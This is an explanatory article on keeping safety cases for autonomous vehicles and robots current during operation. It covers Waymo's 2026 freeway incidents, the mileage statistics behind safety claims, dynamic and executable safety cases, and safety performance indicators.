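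*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two events that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited in particular. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the agency's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November events happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. It will keep the ban until Waymo shows that new measures work.

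Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers says each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

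Clubic also reports an explanation from Philip Koopman, who wrote the account of the Cruise collision. He thinks subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, have caused Waymo trouble since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples. This is an outside expert's opinion, and Waymo's June recall report doesn't mention such a change.

Waymo has a safety case and says it uses the methods in that case to judge whether its cars are ready. The June recall report doesn't describe the case, so it can't show whether the case contained a false claim about construction zones or whether Waymo revised the case after the first incidents.

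Three cars running the same company's software entered the Burlingame closure, so their mistakes were probably not independent. The 95% confidence in the road-works case assumed that the 3,000 approaches were independent. If the images came from 30 sites, with 100 approaches to each, the test would provide much weaker evidence about a site the car had never seen.

### How many miles would be enough?

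A developer might hope to avoid these problems by driving enough before approval to find everything important. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to assess the risk of deaths.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

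e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that they were no worse than average human drivers. This distance comes from dividing 3 by the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover it.

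Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the same figure. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after being hit by another car, which drove off. The US rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 435 million miles, because the condition becomes e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives rn ≈ 4.74.

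The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injury crashes are far more common than deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

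The human figure is the less certain of the two. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo applies a 32% correction to it for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be around three-quarters. Clubic also describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, however, the cars' overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

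Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, a reduction of 55. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo accumulated these miles by operating, so none of them could have supported the original approval. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and relies on its safety case to judge readiness. The software also changed during that time. At the recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than sixteen months to collect 275 million miles on a single unchanged version.

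The comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's data page and, for the latest figures, Clubic. So the cars could be much safer than human drivers on city streets, and California could still be right to keep them off freeways.

### Can people keep the case up to date?

Many safety engineers would reply that safety cases were always supposed to change. British railway regulations of 1994 already required operators to revise a case "whenever it is appropriate". These engineers might argue that if a case is out of date, the operator has failed to maintain it.

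Kelly and McDermid agree that a case should be a living argument, but they found that the standards of the time demanded revision without explaining how to do it. Drawing on discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers, they developed a method with five steps. In the road-works case, with contractors switching from cones to barriers, it would go like this:

1. **Recognise the challenge.** Someone learns about the barriers, perhaps from an incident report or a site visit.
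2. **Express it in the diagram.** The engineer puts a cross over A1, the assumption that the test images represent real sites, and over A2, the assumption that crews mark closures in the usual way.
3. **Trace the impact.** Doubt about a claim or a piece of evidence spreads up to whatever it supports. Doubt about an assumption also spreads down to everything beneath it. A2 applies to the whole strategy, so G2, G3, G4 and all their evidence come into question, along with G1. The rule deliberately flags too much, and the engineer decides which effects are real.
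4. **Choose a repair.** The engineer can weaken the requirement, narrow the context or find new evidence. Here that might mean keeping the car away from sites with barriers until the team has retrained the detector.
5. **Rebuild the argument.** The engineer works down from the highest damaged claim. G1 can stay as it is, G2 has to mention barriers, and Sn1 needs new test results.

A repair may introduce new faults. Once the detector is retrained, its old results for cones may no longer hold, so the engineer has to repeat the process for cones.

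People are good at judging how a change affects a safety case. In Kelly and McDermid's worked example, a nuclear reactor's protection system must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool. The test result still supports the claim with plenty of margin, so they could accept a weaker argument for a while, but Kelly and McDermid think it best to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. They also recommend recording why a change has no effect on some part of the case, so that later reviewers can check the decision.

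One recommendation is to build margins into a safety case from the start, so that they absorb small changes before those reach the higher-level claims. Margins help with known changes, but they can also hide drift. At the road works, the first extra tenth of a second pushed the wet-road stopping distance past 40 metres, but the dry-road margin absorbed it, so nobody saw a reason to refuse the next increase.

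The method is weakest at the first step, because an engineer can't trace the effects of a change that nobody has noticed. Kelly and McDermid admit that noticing a change can be extremely difficult, and that a change in how operators behave may look harmless. Waymo monitors its fleet closely, and in May its committee acted the day after the incidents. But in April, the committee began its review nine days after the first event in Phoenix, and five more events happened the day before it met. It may have been reasonable not to restrict the fleet after one event, but at 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet drives about 5 million miles in nine days.

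Long documents add to the delay. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a 200-page preliminary safety case for tracking aircraft and vehicles on airport surfaces, and warn that updating a case by hand is especially burdensome for teams that release software often. Kelly and McDermid found software tools vital for tracing changes in all but trivial cases, but even with these tools, the diagram shows only some of the connections. For example, a new estimate of a component's failure rate may change a separate calculation that cites it, even though no arrow connects the two.

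Suppose a large safety case contains 500 assumptions, and each becomes false once every five years on average, which makes 100 changes a year. If people take 30 days to notice a change and repair the argument, the case will rely on about eight false assumptions at any moment (100 × 30 ÷ 365). Cutting the delay to ten days would reduce this to about three. Faster upkeep therefore helps, and it may be enough for a plant that changes a few times a year. But a driverless car may reach the next road closure within the hour, and no team of people can revise a safety case that quickly.

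### Was the argument wrong from the start?

Some engineers distrust any safety argument that needs frequent changes. Denney and colleagues list among the principles of the traditional approach that if operating experience forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. On this view, faster updating could make things worse, because developers would find it easier to patch a bad argument than to admit that they should never have relied on it.

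This criticism is fair for some changes. If the city's crews were already using vans and tape on the day of approval, A2 was false then, and the developer only discovered the mistake during operation. Road crews also left gaps between cones long before there were driverless cars. A developer who keeps finding errors of this kind should start to doubt even the parts of the case that nothing has contradicted yet.

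It is less fair when the world has changed. If contractors adopt the barrier two years after approval, the reviewers were right to accept A1 at the time. The reasoning from A1 to G2 is also still sound, since it covered only the detector's performance at sites like those in the test images. The developer may keep the same reasoning for years, provided that somebody keeps checking whether its conditions hold.

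Denney and colleagues similarly want operators to confirm during operation that a system stays within its approved level of risk, and to define in advance what they will update, when, and how often. This allows frequent changes to measured values, such as the share of sites that use barriers. But if engineers have to rework the reasoning itself every few months, they probably didn't understand the car well enough when they asked for approval.

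## What makes a safety case executable?

If people can't revise a safety case quickly enough, software has to do some of the checking. Engineers have proposed this since at least 2008, under names such as dynamic, continuous and executable safety cases, but these terms don't all mean the same thing.

Some people call a safety case executable if software can read it and check it for consistency, and they mean nothing more than that. If an engineer deletes the simulation results (Sn2) from the road-works case, the software reports that G3 has no evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, which rewrites part of the argument whenever a formal analysis changes. But a case can pass every consistency check even if the car it describes drives into closed lanes.

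*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) also re-evaluates claims using data from the running system, and Denney and Pai use "dynamic assurance" in a similar sense. At the road works, the car could log the distance at which it first detected each set of cones. If that distance was repeatedly below 40 metres, the software would mark G2 as unsupported, even if nobody had opened the diagram for months.

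*Consensus Building and In-operation Assurance for Service Dependability* (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2012) describes a design in which a measurement outside its agreed range triggers a response that people approved in advance. Triggering a response is harder to justify than only reporting the measurement, because a mistake in the safety case could then cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

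In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed doing part of the approval process while a system is running, without replacing approval before use. Certifiers normally examine a system in its final form, but some systems change their configuration, or even create new functions, during operation. He also argued that accidents had become rare in the conditions designers anticipated, so attention was turning to unanticipated ones.

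He writes a safety argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold for the design S, the requirement R follows. Engineers then have an explicit list of assumptions, some of which software can check during operation. A false assumption isn't always dangerous. For example, A₂ may be false on the far side of the city, but a car that never goes there is at no greater risk. The right response may therefore be anything from a log entry to an immediate recovery.

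Software can't check every assumption. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made wild movements after its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure was designed on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Rushby says that monitoring this assumption directly wouldn't have been feasible, because a system can't always detect which of its parts are faulty. He also suggests comparing the software's behaviour in operation with its behaviour in tests. A difference might reveal an unwritten assumption, or only an untested situation. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, a paper from Rushby's research institute, SRI, calls the general approach "just-in-time certification".

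In Japan, the DEOS project implemented a related idea in software. Its D-Case notation adds two elements to GSN: a monitoring node, which represents evidence from the running system, and an external node, which links to another system's case. In Matsuno and Yamamoto's example, if a task uses more than 50% of a computer's processor, the control software reduces the task's use. Operators can change the task, the resource or the limit, and the tool generates the code.

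The tool runs only responses that the people concerned have agreed on and stored as D-Cases. Operating staff had previously written the scripts for these responses themselves, according to JST (2013), Japan's science and technology agency. If a response fails, people return to the requirements and the risk analysis. The project showed a web server with this kind of monitoring at a Japanese trade fair in 2011. Slowing down a task on a web server by mistake does little harm, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the same approach would be safe in a car.

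Engineers in Germany developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) in the early 2010s. A ConSert contains guarantees that the developer has already argued for, each valid only while stated conditions hold. Most of the safety engineering still happens before operation, but Schneider et al. describe ConSerts as shifting the final certification step to operation. They apply the approach to vehicles that drive in a platoon.

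Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced dynamic safety cases in 2015, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* presents their method as a cycle of four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Engineers first identify the main sources of doubt in the case and choose a quantity to measure for each. For A1, this might be the share of road closures that look like the test images. They monitor these quantities using sensors, maintenance records and incident reports. They analyse whether the data have crossed a threshold and how far to trust the claims involved. Finally, they respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

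Habli gives two examples of automatic responses, neither of which controls the aircraft. One removes a branch of the argument when traffic becomes denser than assumed. The other assigns an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops too low.

The cycle can only help with doubts that somebody has identified. Habli responds that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

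Later work extends the idea to systems that reconfigure themselves while running. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic safety cases with modular ones, which divide the argument into connected parts.

### The four parts

To re-evaluate a safety case, software needs the argument in a formal data model, links from its claims to data, and a rule for combining the results for lower-level claims to evaluate higher-level ones. It also needs a defined response for when a claim is no longer supported.

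A person who sees a circle labelled "Detector results" in a GSN diagram knows what evidence to look for, but software can't retrieve that evidence because the label doesn't link to it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an international standard from the Object Management Group, solves this by defining how to store a safety case as data. A metamodel defines which kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect.

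A SACM case has three kinds of package. Argument packages hold the claims and the reasoning that connects them, terminology packages hold the terms the claims use, and artifact packages hold records of the evidence and other engineering documents. Any element can cite any other. Each claim also has a status, such as "asserted", "assumed" or "needs support", so software can list the unfinished branches.

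Wei and colleagues make particular use of the artifact records, each of which stores a document's type and location and can include a short program that reads the document and returns true or false. The record for Sn1 could point to the detector's test results, with a program that checks whether the detector missed no more than one approach in 1,000 and whether the car still runs the tested version. The version check would fail as soon as the developer installed a retrained detector.

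Links to live data work similarly, except that the file keeps changing. Denney and colleagues attach conditions to evidence, for example that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Choosing what to measure is a separate, difficult problem.

To combine results, Denney and colleagues colour each goal green (high confidence), orange (uncertainty) or red (little or no confidence). A goal is green only if all its sub-goals are green. Their strict rule makes a goal red if any sub-goal is red, while their permissive rule makes it red only if at least one sub-goal is red and none is green.

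The choice of rule matters at the road works. Suppose G2 (detecting the cones) is red, while G3 (planning a path) and G4 (stopping when unsure) are green. The strict rule makes G1 red. The permissive rule gives G1 no colour, because G1 can't be red when two sub-goals are green, and it can't be green or orange when one is red. The strict rule also suits this case better, since good path planning doesn't make up for a failure to see the cones.

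The response to a failed claim can be a message to an engineer, a restriction on where the car may drive, or a command to stop. The developer has to define it in advance because there may be no time to discuss it when the claim fails.

### ACCESS on an underwater vehicle

Wei and colleagues' method, ACCESS, covers safety work from the first hazard analysis to evaluation during operation. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. It could hit something, or make a splash that endangers the people and equipment around the pond. A component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot and slows or diverts the vehicle when an obstacle is too close.

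The method has seven steps:

1. **Plan the case.** The team specifies what the vehicle must do and in what environment, analyses the hazards, and divides the functions among subsystems.
2. **Create the case.** The team models the architecture and writes a module of argument for the whole vehicle, supported by modules for the hardware platform, the operator, the Last Response Engine and the autopilot. The top module is valid only if the other four are.
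3. **Refine the case.** Engineers analyse how each subsystem could fail and develop its argument. One spreadsheet gives failure rates for the power supply of the proximity sensor.
4. **Check the models.** The central claim is that when the Last Response Engine senses a close stationary obstacle, it tells the autopilot to enter a high-caution mode and slow to 0.1 metres per second. Software checks the change of mode and the speed command against a model of the component's behaviour. A proof tool called Isabelle checks that the component can never get stuck.
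5. **Evaluate the case.** The team builds and tests the vehicle, then runs all the checks from within the case. When Wei and colleagues deliberately broke a proof, their tool put an error mark on the evidence that relied on it.
6. **Make parts of it dynamic.** The static argument trusts the sensors because of their calculated failure rates. Wei and colleagues add a claim that the obstacle readings stay within a valid range.
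7. **Evaluate during operation.** Software runs the checks on the dynamic parts again every 50 milliseconds.

An automatic check can detect when a changed assumption puts a design below its safety target, as the power supply in step 3 shows. Its safety-related parts have a combined failure rate of 129 per billion hours. Of these failures, 8.5 would violate a safety goal and have no mechanism to catch them, so the design handles 93.4% of failures (1 − 8.5 ÷ 129), above the 90% target. This calculation assumes that error correction catches 99% of the microcontroller's memory faults. If an engineer changed that figure to 90%, the result would fall to 86.4%, and the tool would flag the evidence on its next run.

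In step 7, the evaluation reports whether the case is still valid but "shall not take control of the system in any form". This prevents a fault in the evaluation software from directly controlling the vehicle. The vehicle may use the result to trigger a safe state, but if it stops whenever the case is reported invalid, a false alarm will still stop it.

Another weakness is that the case would count the obstacle readings as valid even if the sensor had never been switched on. The check on these readings requires distances of no more than 50 metres in each horizontal direction, depths from 0 to 10 metres, and speeds of no more than 5 metres per second. Before the first reading arrives, the model contains zeros, which pass all these tests. Only the timestamp, set to −1, shows that there is no reading, and the rule doesn't check it. A condition like Denney and colleagues' requirement for a recent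 signal would solve this.

Wei and colleagues tested the runtime evaluation with simulated data because the vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials. They later say that this vehicle and a search-and-rescue robot "were deployed in a realistic environment", but the results they report are about the development process and the tool.

In one of those experiments, three engineers each developed the vehicle's power supply unit using ACCESS. The engineer using Wei and colleagues' tool took 87 minutes, the one using other modelling tools took 262, and the one working by hand took 505 without attempting the last two steps. For the robot's navigation unit, the times were 105, 502 and 1,143 minutes. With only one engineer per method, some of the gap could come from differences between the engineers.

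Evaluation speed is a bigger concern during operation. The tool took 4.1 seconds to evaluate 5,689 model elements, the most that either design needed. A car at 50 km/h covers 57 metres in that time, almost twice its stopping distance on a dry road. Evaluating just 109 elements took 0.1 seconds, twice the 50-millisecond interval. Frequent evaluation would therefore have to cover only a small part of the case or use faster software.

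### One cycle at the road works

The cycle below uses the strict combining rule. A claim is "unsupported" when the case no longer gives a good reason to believe it, though the claim may still be true.

```
repeat every cycle:
    for each context, assumption and item of evidence:
        if it has no link to data: keep the reviewers' judgement
        else if its data are missing or too old: mark it UNKNOWN
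        else if its rule holds: mark it SUPPORTED
        else: mark it UNSUPPORTED

    for each claim, from the bottom of the argument to the top:
        if anything it relies on is UNSUPPORTED: mark it UNSUPPORTED
        else if anything it relies on is UNKNOWN: mark it UNKNOWN
        else: mark it SUPPORTED

    for each claim whose mark has changed:
        record the change and its cause
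        report it and look up the agreed response
```

Suppose the city's contractors have started using the new plastic barrier. The cars save images of every closure they pass, and software compares them with the detector's test images. The developer requires at least 190 of the last 200 closures to resemble the test images, but now only 170 do.

| Element | What software can check | What a reader has to judge | Result |
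|---|---|---|---|
| C1: street conditions | Speed limit, lighting, snow | Whether these limits are the right ones | Supported |
| C2: meaning of "acceptably safely" | Nothing | How a careful driver would behave | Supported at approval |
| A1: test images represent real sites | Share of recent closures that resemble them | Whether the differences matter | Unsupported |
| A2: crews mark closures in the usual way | Nothing | Whether their habits have changed | Supported at approval |
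| J1: every hazard traces to a task | Whether each listed hazard has a link | Whether the list is complete | Supported |
| Sn1–Sn3: test results | Whether the car runs the tested version | Whether the tests were good enough | Supported |
| G2: detects the cones in time | Logged detection distances | Whether the car passed any closure without detecting it | Unsupported |
| G3: plans a safe path | Logged distances from the closed area | Whether the path suited the situation | Supported |
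| G4: stops safely when unsure | Whether it stopped each time it was unsure | Whether it should have been unsure more often | Supported |
| G1: handles road works acceptably safely | Only the marks below it | Whether the three tasks are enough | Unsupported |

The test result in Sn1 is still correct, but G2 also relies on A1, so both G2 and G1 lose their support. The agreed response might be to keep the cars away from sites with barriers and ask an engineer to review the case.

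The software's result is still too optimistic. An engineer using Kelly and McDermid's method would also question A2, and therefore G3 and G4. The software doesn't flag them because A2 has no link to data, so the developer shouldn't take G4's mark as proof that the car will stop safely at a barrier.

### What the argument adds to a monitor

A simpler design could do some of this without a safety case. A runtime monitor could detect snow or a dirty camera and stop the car. In a Simplex-style system, an idea from the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complicated controller is normally in charge. If the system gets too close to an unsafe state, a switch gives control to a simple, well-verified controller. The underwater vehicle's Last Response Engine does a similar job, and it works whether or not anything evaluates the safety case.

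The argument adds a record of which safety claim a violation undermines and what else relies on that claim. If the vehicle's obstacle readings go out of range, the monitor reports a sensor fault. The argument shows that the Last Response Engine's claim about slowing down depends on the same sensors, so this backup may be unreliable when the vehicle needs it.

The argument also helps engineers decide what to monitor. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps worked out the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The backup systems didn't start because they required both control computers to have failed.

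Checking the computer against its own low-level requirements wouldn't have revealed the problem. Rushby suggests checking a condition on the whole system, such as whether the pumps run at least once an hour. Engineers are more likely to think of this condition if they start from the claim that the engines will have fuel.

A local response to a fault can also do more harm than the fault itself. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were recovering from a real loss of control when their displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the software classified as implausible, so it reset the system. If the safety argument had included recovery among the claims that rely on the displays, the designers could have seen the danger of this reset.

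An executable safety case is less useful if every violation leads to the same response. A robot that always halts can do so without identifying which claim failed, although its operators may need to know before they restart it. A small switch that stops the robot is also easier to verify than a program that evaluates a large argument. For a car, it makes sense to let a monitor handle immediate danger and use the safety case to decide what the fleet may do next.

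### What engineers have built so far

In 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues published a continuous assurance framework with three stages, covering design, operation, and changes to the system after deployment. They have built the design stage. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility, slows down when it detects raised radiation, and stops when radiation reaches a critical level.

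A program called PRISM calculates the probability of different outcomes in a model of the patrol. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plugin runs PRISM again and rebuilds the argument in GSN. Each property gets its own sub-goal, linked to its formula and the result. A second program, FDR4, examined all 209 states in its model of the safety controller and proved that the controller can't get stuck. Engineers still have to link FDR4's results to the argument by hand.

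Machine-generated evidence of this kind removes copying errors, but somebody still has to read the formulas. One PRISM property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's caution mode. The formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded correctly once and ignored the next warning would satisfy it. The plugin would still add the result to the safety case as evidence, and a reader who trusted the English description would wrongly conclude that PRISM had proved the robot always responds.

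The operating stage is still a proposal. After the plugin generates the argument, engineers insert placeholders by hand for a monitor's condition or a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95. Software would reopen a goal when a monitor found a violation or the score fell below the minimum. Engineers would then decide what evidence to regenerate first, based on its cost and its importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, the confidence updates and much of the automated change analysis to future work.

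Other projects have built more of the operating stage, but mostly for demonstrations. Denney and colleagues' tool updates the colours in an argument and connects its measurements to simulations, and Wei and colleagues' tool re-evaluates claims from simulated sensor data. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) propose linking the safety case to the software operators already use to monitor remote vehicles. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports that practical applications "remain scarce" even for robots that work beside people in factories.

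## How are claims tied to measurements from the running system?

Software can re-evaluate a claim only after someone has decided what to measure and which results would count against the claim. UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case.

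*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, explains each term in the definition. The metric is a measured value, such as incidents per million kilometres, so a calculated failure rate doesn't qualify. The value is compared with a threshold, and if it fails that test, the claim is false. A number without a threshold and a claim isn't an SPI. For example, a camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough alongside other sensors but dangerous on its own.

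Denney and Pai also give each indicator an exposure, which is the amount of operation it covers. An indicator for the road-works car could look like this:

| Part | Road-works example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Approaches on which the car first detected the cones from less than 40 metres away |
| Threshold | No more than 10 |
| Exposure | The fleet's last 10,000 approaches |
| Claim | G2: the car detects the cones in time |

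The exposure matters because a single event often proves nothing. Koopman and Kane point out that if a safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, a single car's incident may be the one allowed for. Only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many. An SPI therefore differs from a runtime monitor, which has to determine within a fraction of a second whether one car should stop.

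A violated indicator counts against its claim, but *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a claim can be false while its indicator is satisfied. Suppose the road-works fleet has eight late detections in 10,000 approaches, all among the 500 approaches it made in heavy rain. The indicator is satisfied, but the rate of late detections in heavy rain is 16 in 1,000, far over the limit.

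### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm and failures that have already happened, such as collisions and injuries. Leading indicators are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. Under UL 4600, a safety case cannot rely on lagging indicators alone.

Hopkins (2009) quotes the Baker Panel, which examined BP's safety practices after the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion. The panel found that BP's reliance on "lagging, after-the-fact indicators" had made it harder to detect deteriorating safety.

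The leading indicators for driverless cars that Koopman describes in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) include near misses and broken traffic rules. Others reveal problems that the car's safety features hide. For example, passengers won't notice if one of a car's two computers keeps crashing, because the other takes over. But if both computers crash independently and ten times as often as the designers assumed, they will be down together about a hundred times as often. Koopman also recommends measuring how often a fallback works. If the safety case assumes 99% and the true figure is 90%, the fallback fails ten times as often as assumed.

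A leading indicator could also have caught the practical drift at the road works, where engineers added three tenths of a second to the car's reaction time over a year. The metric would be the distance at which the car detects the cones minus the distance it needs to stop on a wet road, and the threshold would be zero. The first added tenth of a second raises the wet-road stopping distance to about 40.5 metres, so detecting the cones from 40 metres would violate the indicator even in a dry summer.

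A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. In the same example, complaints about unnecessary braking fell while the car became more dangerous, so a developer who used complaints as an indicator would have been misled. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later data from lagging indicators, and recalibrating the leading indicators.

### Starting from the argument

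Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the monitors from the safety case, whereas developers often monitor whatever data they have or rely on an engineer's judgement of what matters. Before the system enters use, analysts ask what could happen in operation to make each element of the safety argument false. They write each answer as a challenge claim and identify the counter-evidence that would support it. For each piece of counter-evidence, they decide what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result will trigger a review.

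These examples come from their safety case for a driverless car's object detector:

| Claim | Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | The rate exceeds the test result by 10% |
| The tests cover the conditions the car will meet | Conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
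| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone has changed the vehicle | Records of new sensors or processors | Any such change |
| The design contains no hazardous errors | Someone has found an error | Software bug reports | Any error in object detection |
| The development process was sound | The car runs different software | Software version | An unapproved version is running |

Several of these monitors are office procedures, such as checking maintenance records. At the road works, the same approach could supply the missing link between data and A2, the assumption that crews mark closures in the usual way. The challenge to A2 is that crews have started marking closures differently. The counter-evidence could be reports from remote assistants who see vans and tape where they expected cones, and the trigger could be five such reports in a month.

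The 10% trigger is unreliable when few misses are expected. The detector missed no closures in the road-works tests, so the expected number is zero and the first miss on the road would trigger a review. Even when engineers expect some misses, chance alone can set off the trigger, because the actual number typically varies by about √N around an expected N. Engineers need to expect about 270 misses (1.645² ÷ 0.1²) for a 10% excess to stand out from this variation with 95% confidence. A fleet small enough or good enough to have only a few misses a month would take years to reach that number.

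Reaching a trigger doesn't always mean the claim is false. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set the 10% trigger to be stricter than the safety requirement, so it gives an early warning, whereas under UL 4600's definition a violation means the claim is false. A developer could use both kinds of threshold, as long as they identify the kind of each one in the safety case.

After a trigger, engineers trace which parts of the case it affects. They must then either act, for example by limiting the car's speed, or record a rebuttal. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the rebuttal that there have been no significant incidents. Relying on this is risky because practical drift also produces no incidents until the margin runs out. Their other example is that a second way of detecting pedestrians is making up for the shortfall. This rebuttal is better because engineers can test it.

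The method finds only the challenges that analysts can foresee, but it leaves a record of which elements they considered, so a reviewer can look for any they missed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left it to later case studies to test whether independent engineers could apply the method and whether the monitors worked in operation.

### Starting from the accident

Denney and Pai derive indicators from a bow-tie diagram. The hazard is in the middle, with its possible causes, called threats, on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left keep threats from causing the hazard, and those on the right keep the hazard from causing harm.

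In their example, an aircraft taxis itself along a wet runway at 25 knots, at dusk in poor visibility. The hazard is that it strays too far from the centreline. The threats include a malfunctioning controller and centreline markings that the camera can't see. One barrier on the left disengages the machine-learned perception when it becomes unreliable, and one on the right is emergency braking. The consequence is a runway excursion, where the aircraft leaves the side of the runway.

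Each threat and consequence has a probability, and each barrier has a probability of working. Denney and Pai turn these numbers into indicators. If the target level of safety is one excursion per million taxi operations, the indicator is:

excursions ≤ 1 in 1,000,000 taxi operations

Suppose 10% of all taxi operations take place in the wet, dim conditions of the example. A million operations then include 100,000 in those conditions, so Denney and Pai change the exposure:

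excursions in these conditions ≤ 1 in 100,000 taxi operations

The second indicator allows a rate ten times as high as the first. One excursion in every 100,000 of these operations amounts to one per million overall (0.1 × 1/100,000), which leaves none of the target for the other 90% of operations. If the developer divided all taxiing into ten such contexts and gave each the same indicator, the fleet could have ten excursions in a million operations without violating any of the ten indicators. Denney and Pai say that developers must first divide the target among the contexts, but their example skips this step. If each of the ten contexts gets an equal share, the indicator should allow one excursion per million operations in that context.

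The barriers get indicators in a similar way. The barrier that disengages the perception failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so it worked 75% of the time. Denney and Pai set a somewhat higher standard for operation of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations.

But the barrier isn't needed in every operation. Denney and Pai count every operation without a failure as a success, even if the markings were visible throughout. In their example, the markings are obscured in about 5% of operations. If the barrier is needed only then, a barrier that never worked would still satisfy the indicator about 99% of the time, because ten operations rarely include more than two in which it is needed. The exposure should count only the times the barrier was needed. At 5%, it would take about 200 operations to reach ten.

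Denney and Pai use the bow-tie because an indicator attached only to an argument can show which claim has failed but not how much the risk has changed. The diagram connects each barrier to the probability of an accident, which engineers can recalculate as the counts come in. However, a bow-tie has no obvious place for a poor design review or an unapproved software version, both of which the argument-based method catches. The two methods are compatible, and Denney and Pai also attach indicators to claims and assumptions.

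### Robots that work beside people

Standards are another source of indicators. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a 2025 study by Laure Buysse, Mohammed Tloul and colleagues, uses the standards for collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. The main one is EN ISO 10218. According to OSHwiki, its 2025 revision added the requirements for cobots, which had been in a separate specification.

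Buysse and colleagues look for indicators that engineers can extract from the safety case and that are also meaningful while the robot is running. They examine what they call monitorability, assessability and updateability for features such as force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding, in which a person moves the arm directly.

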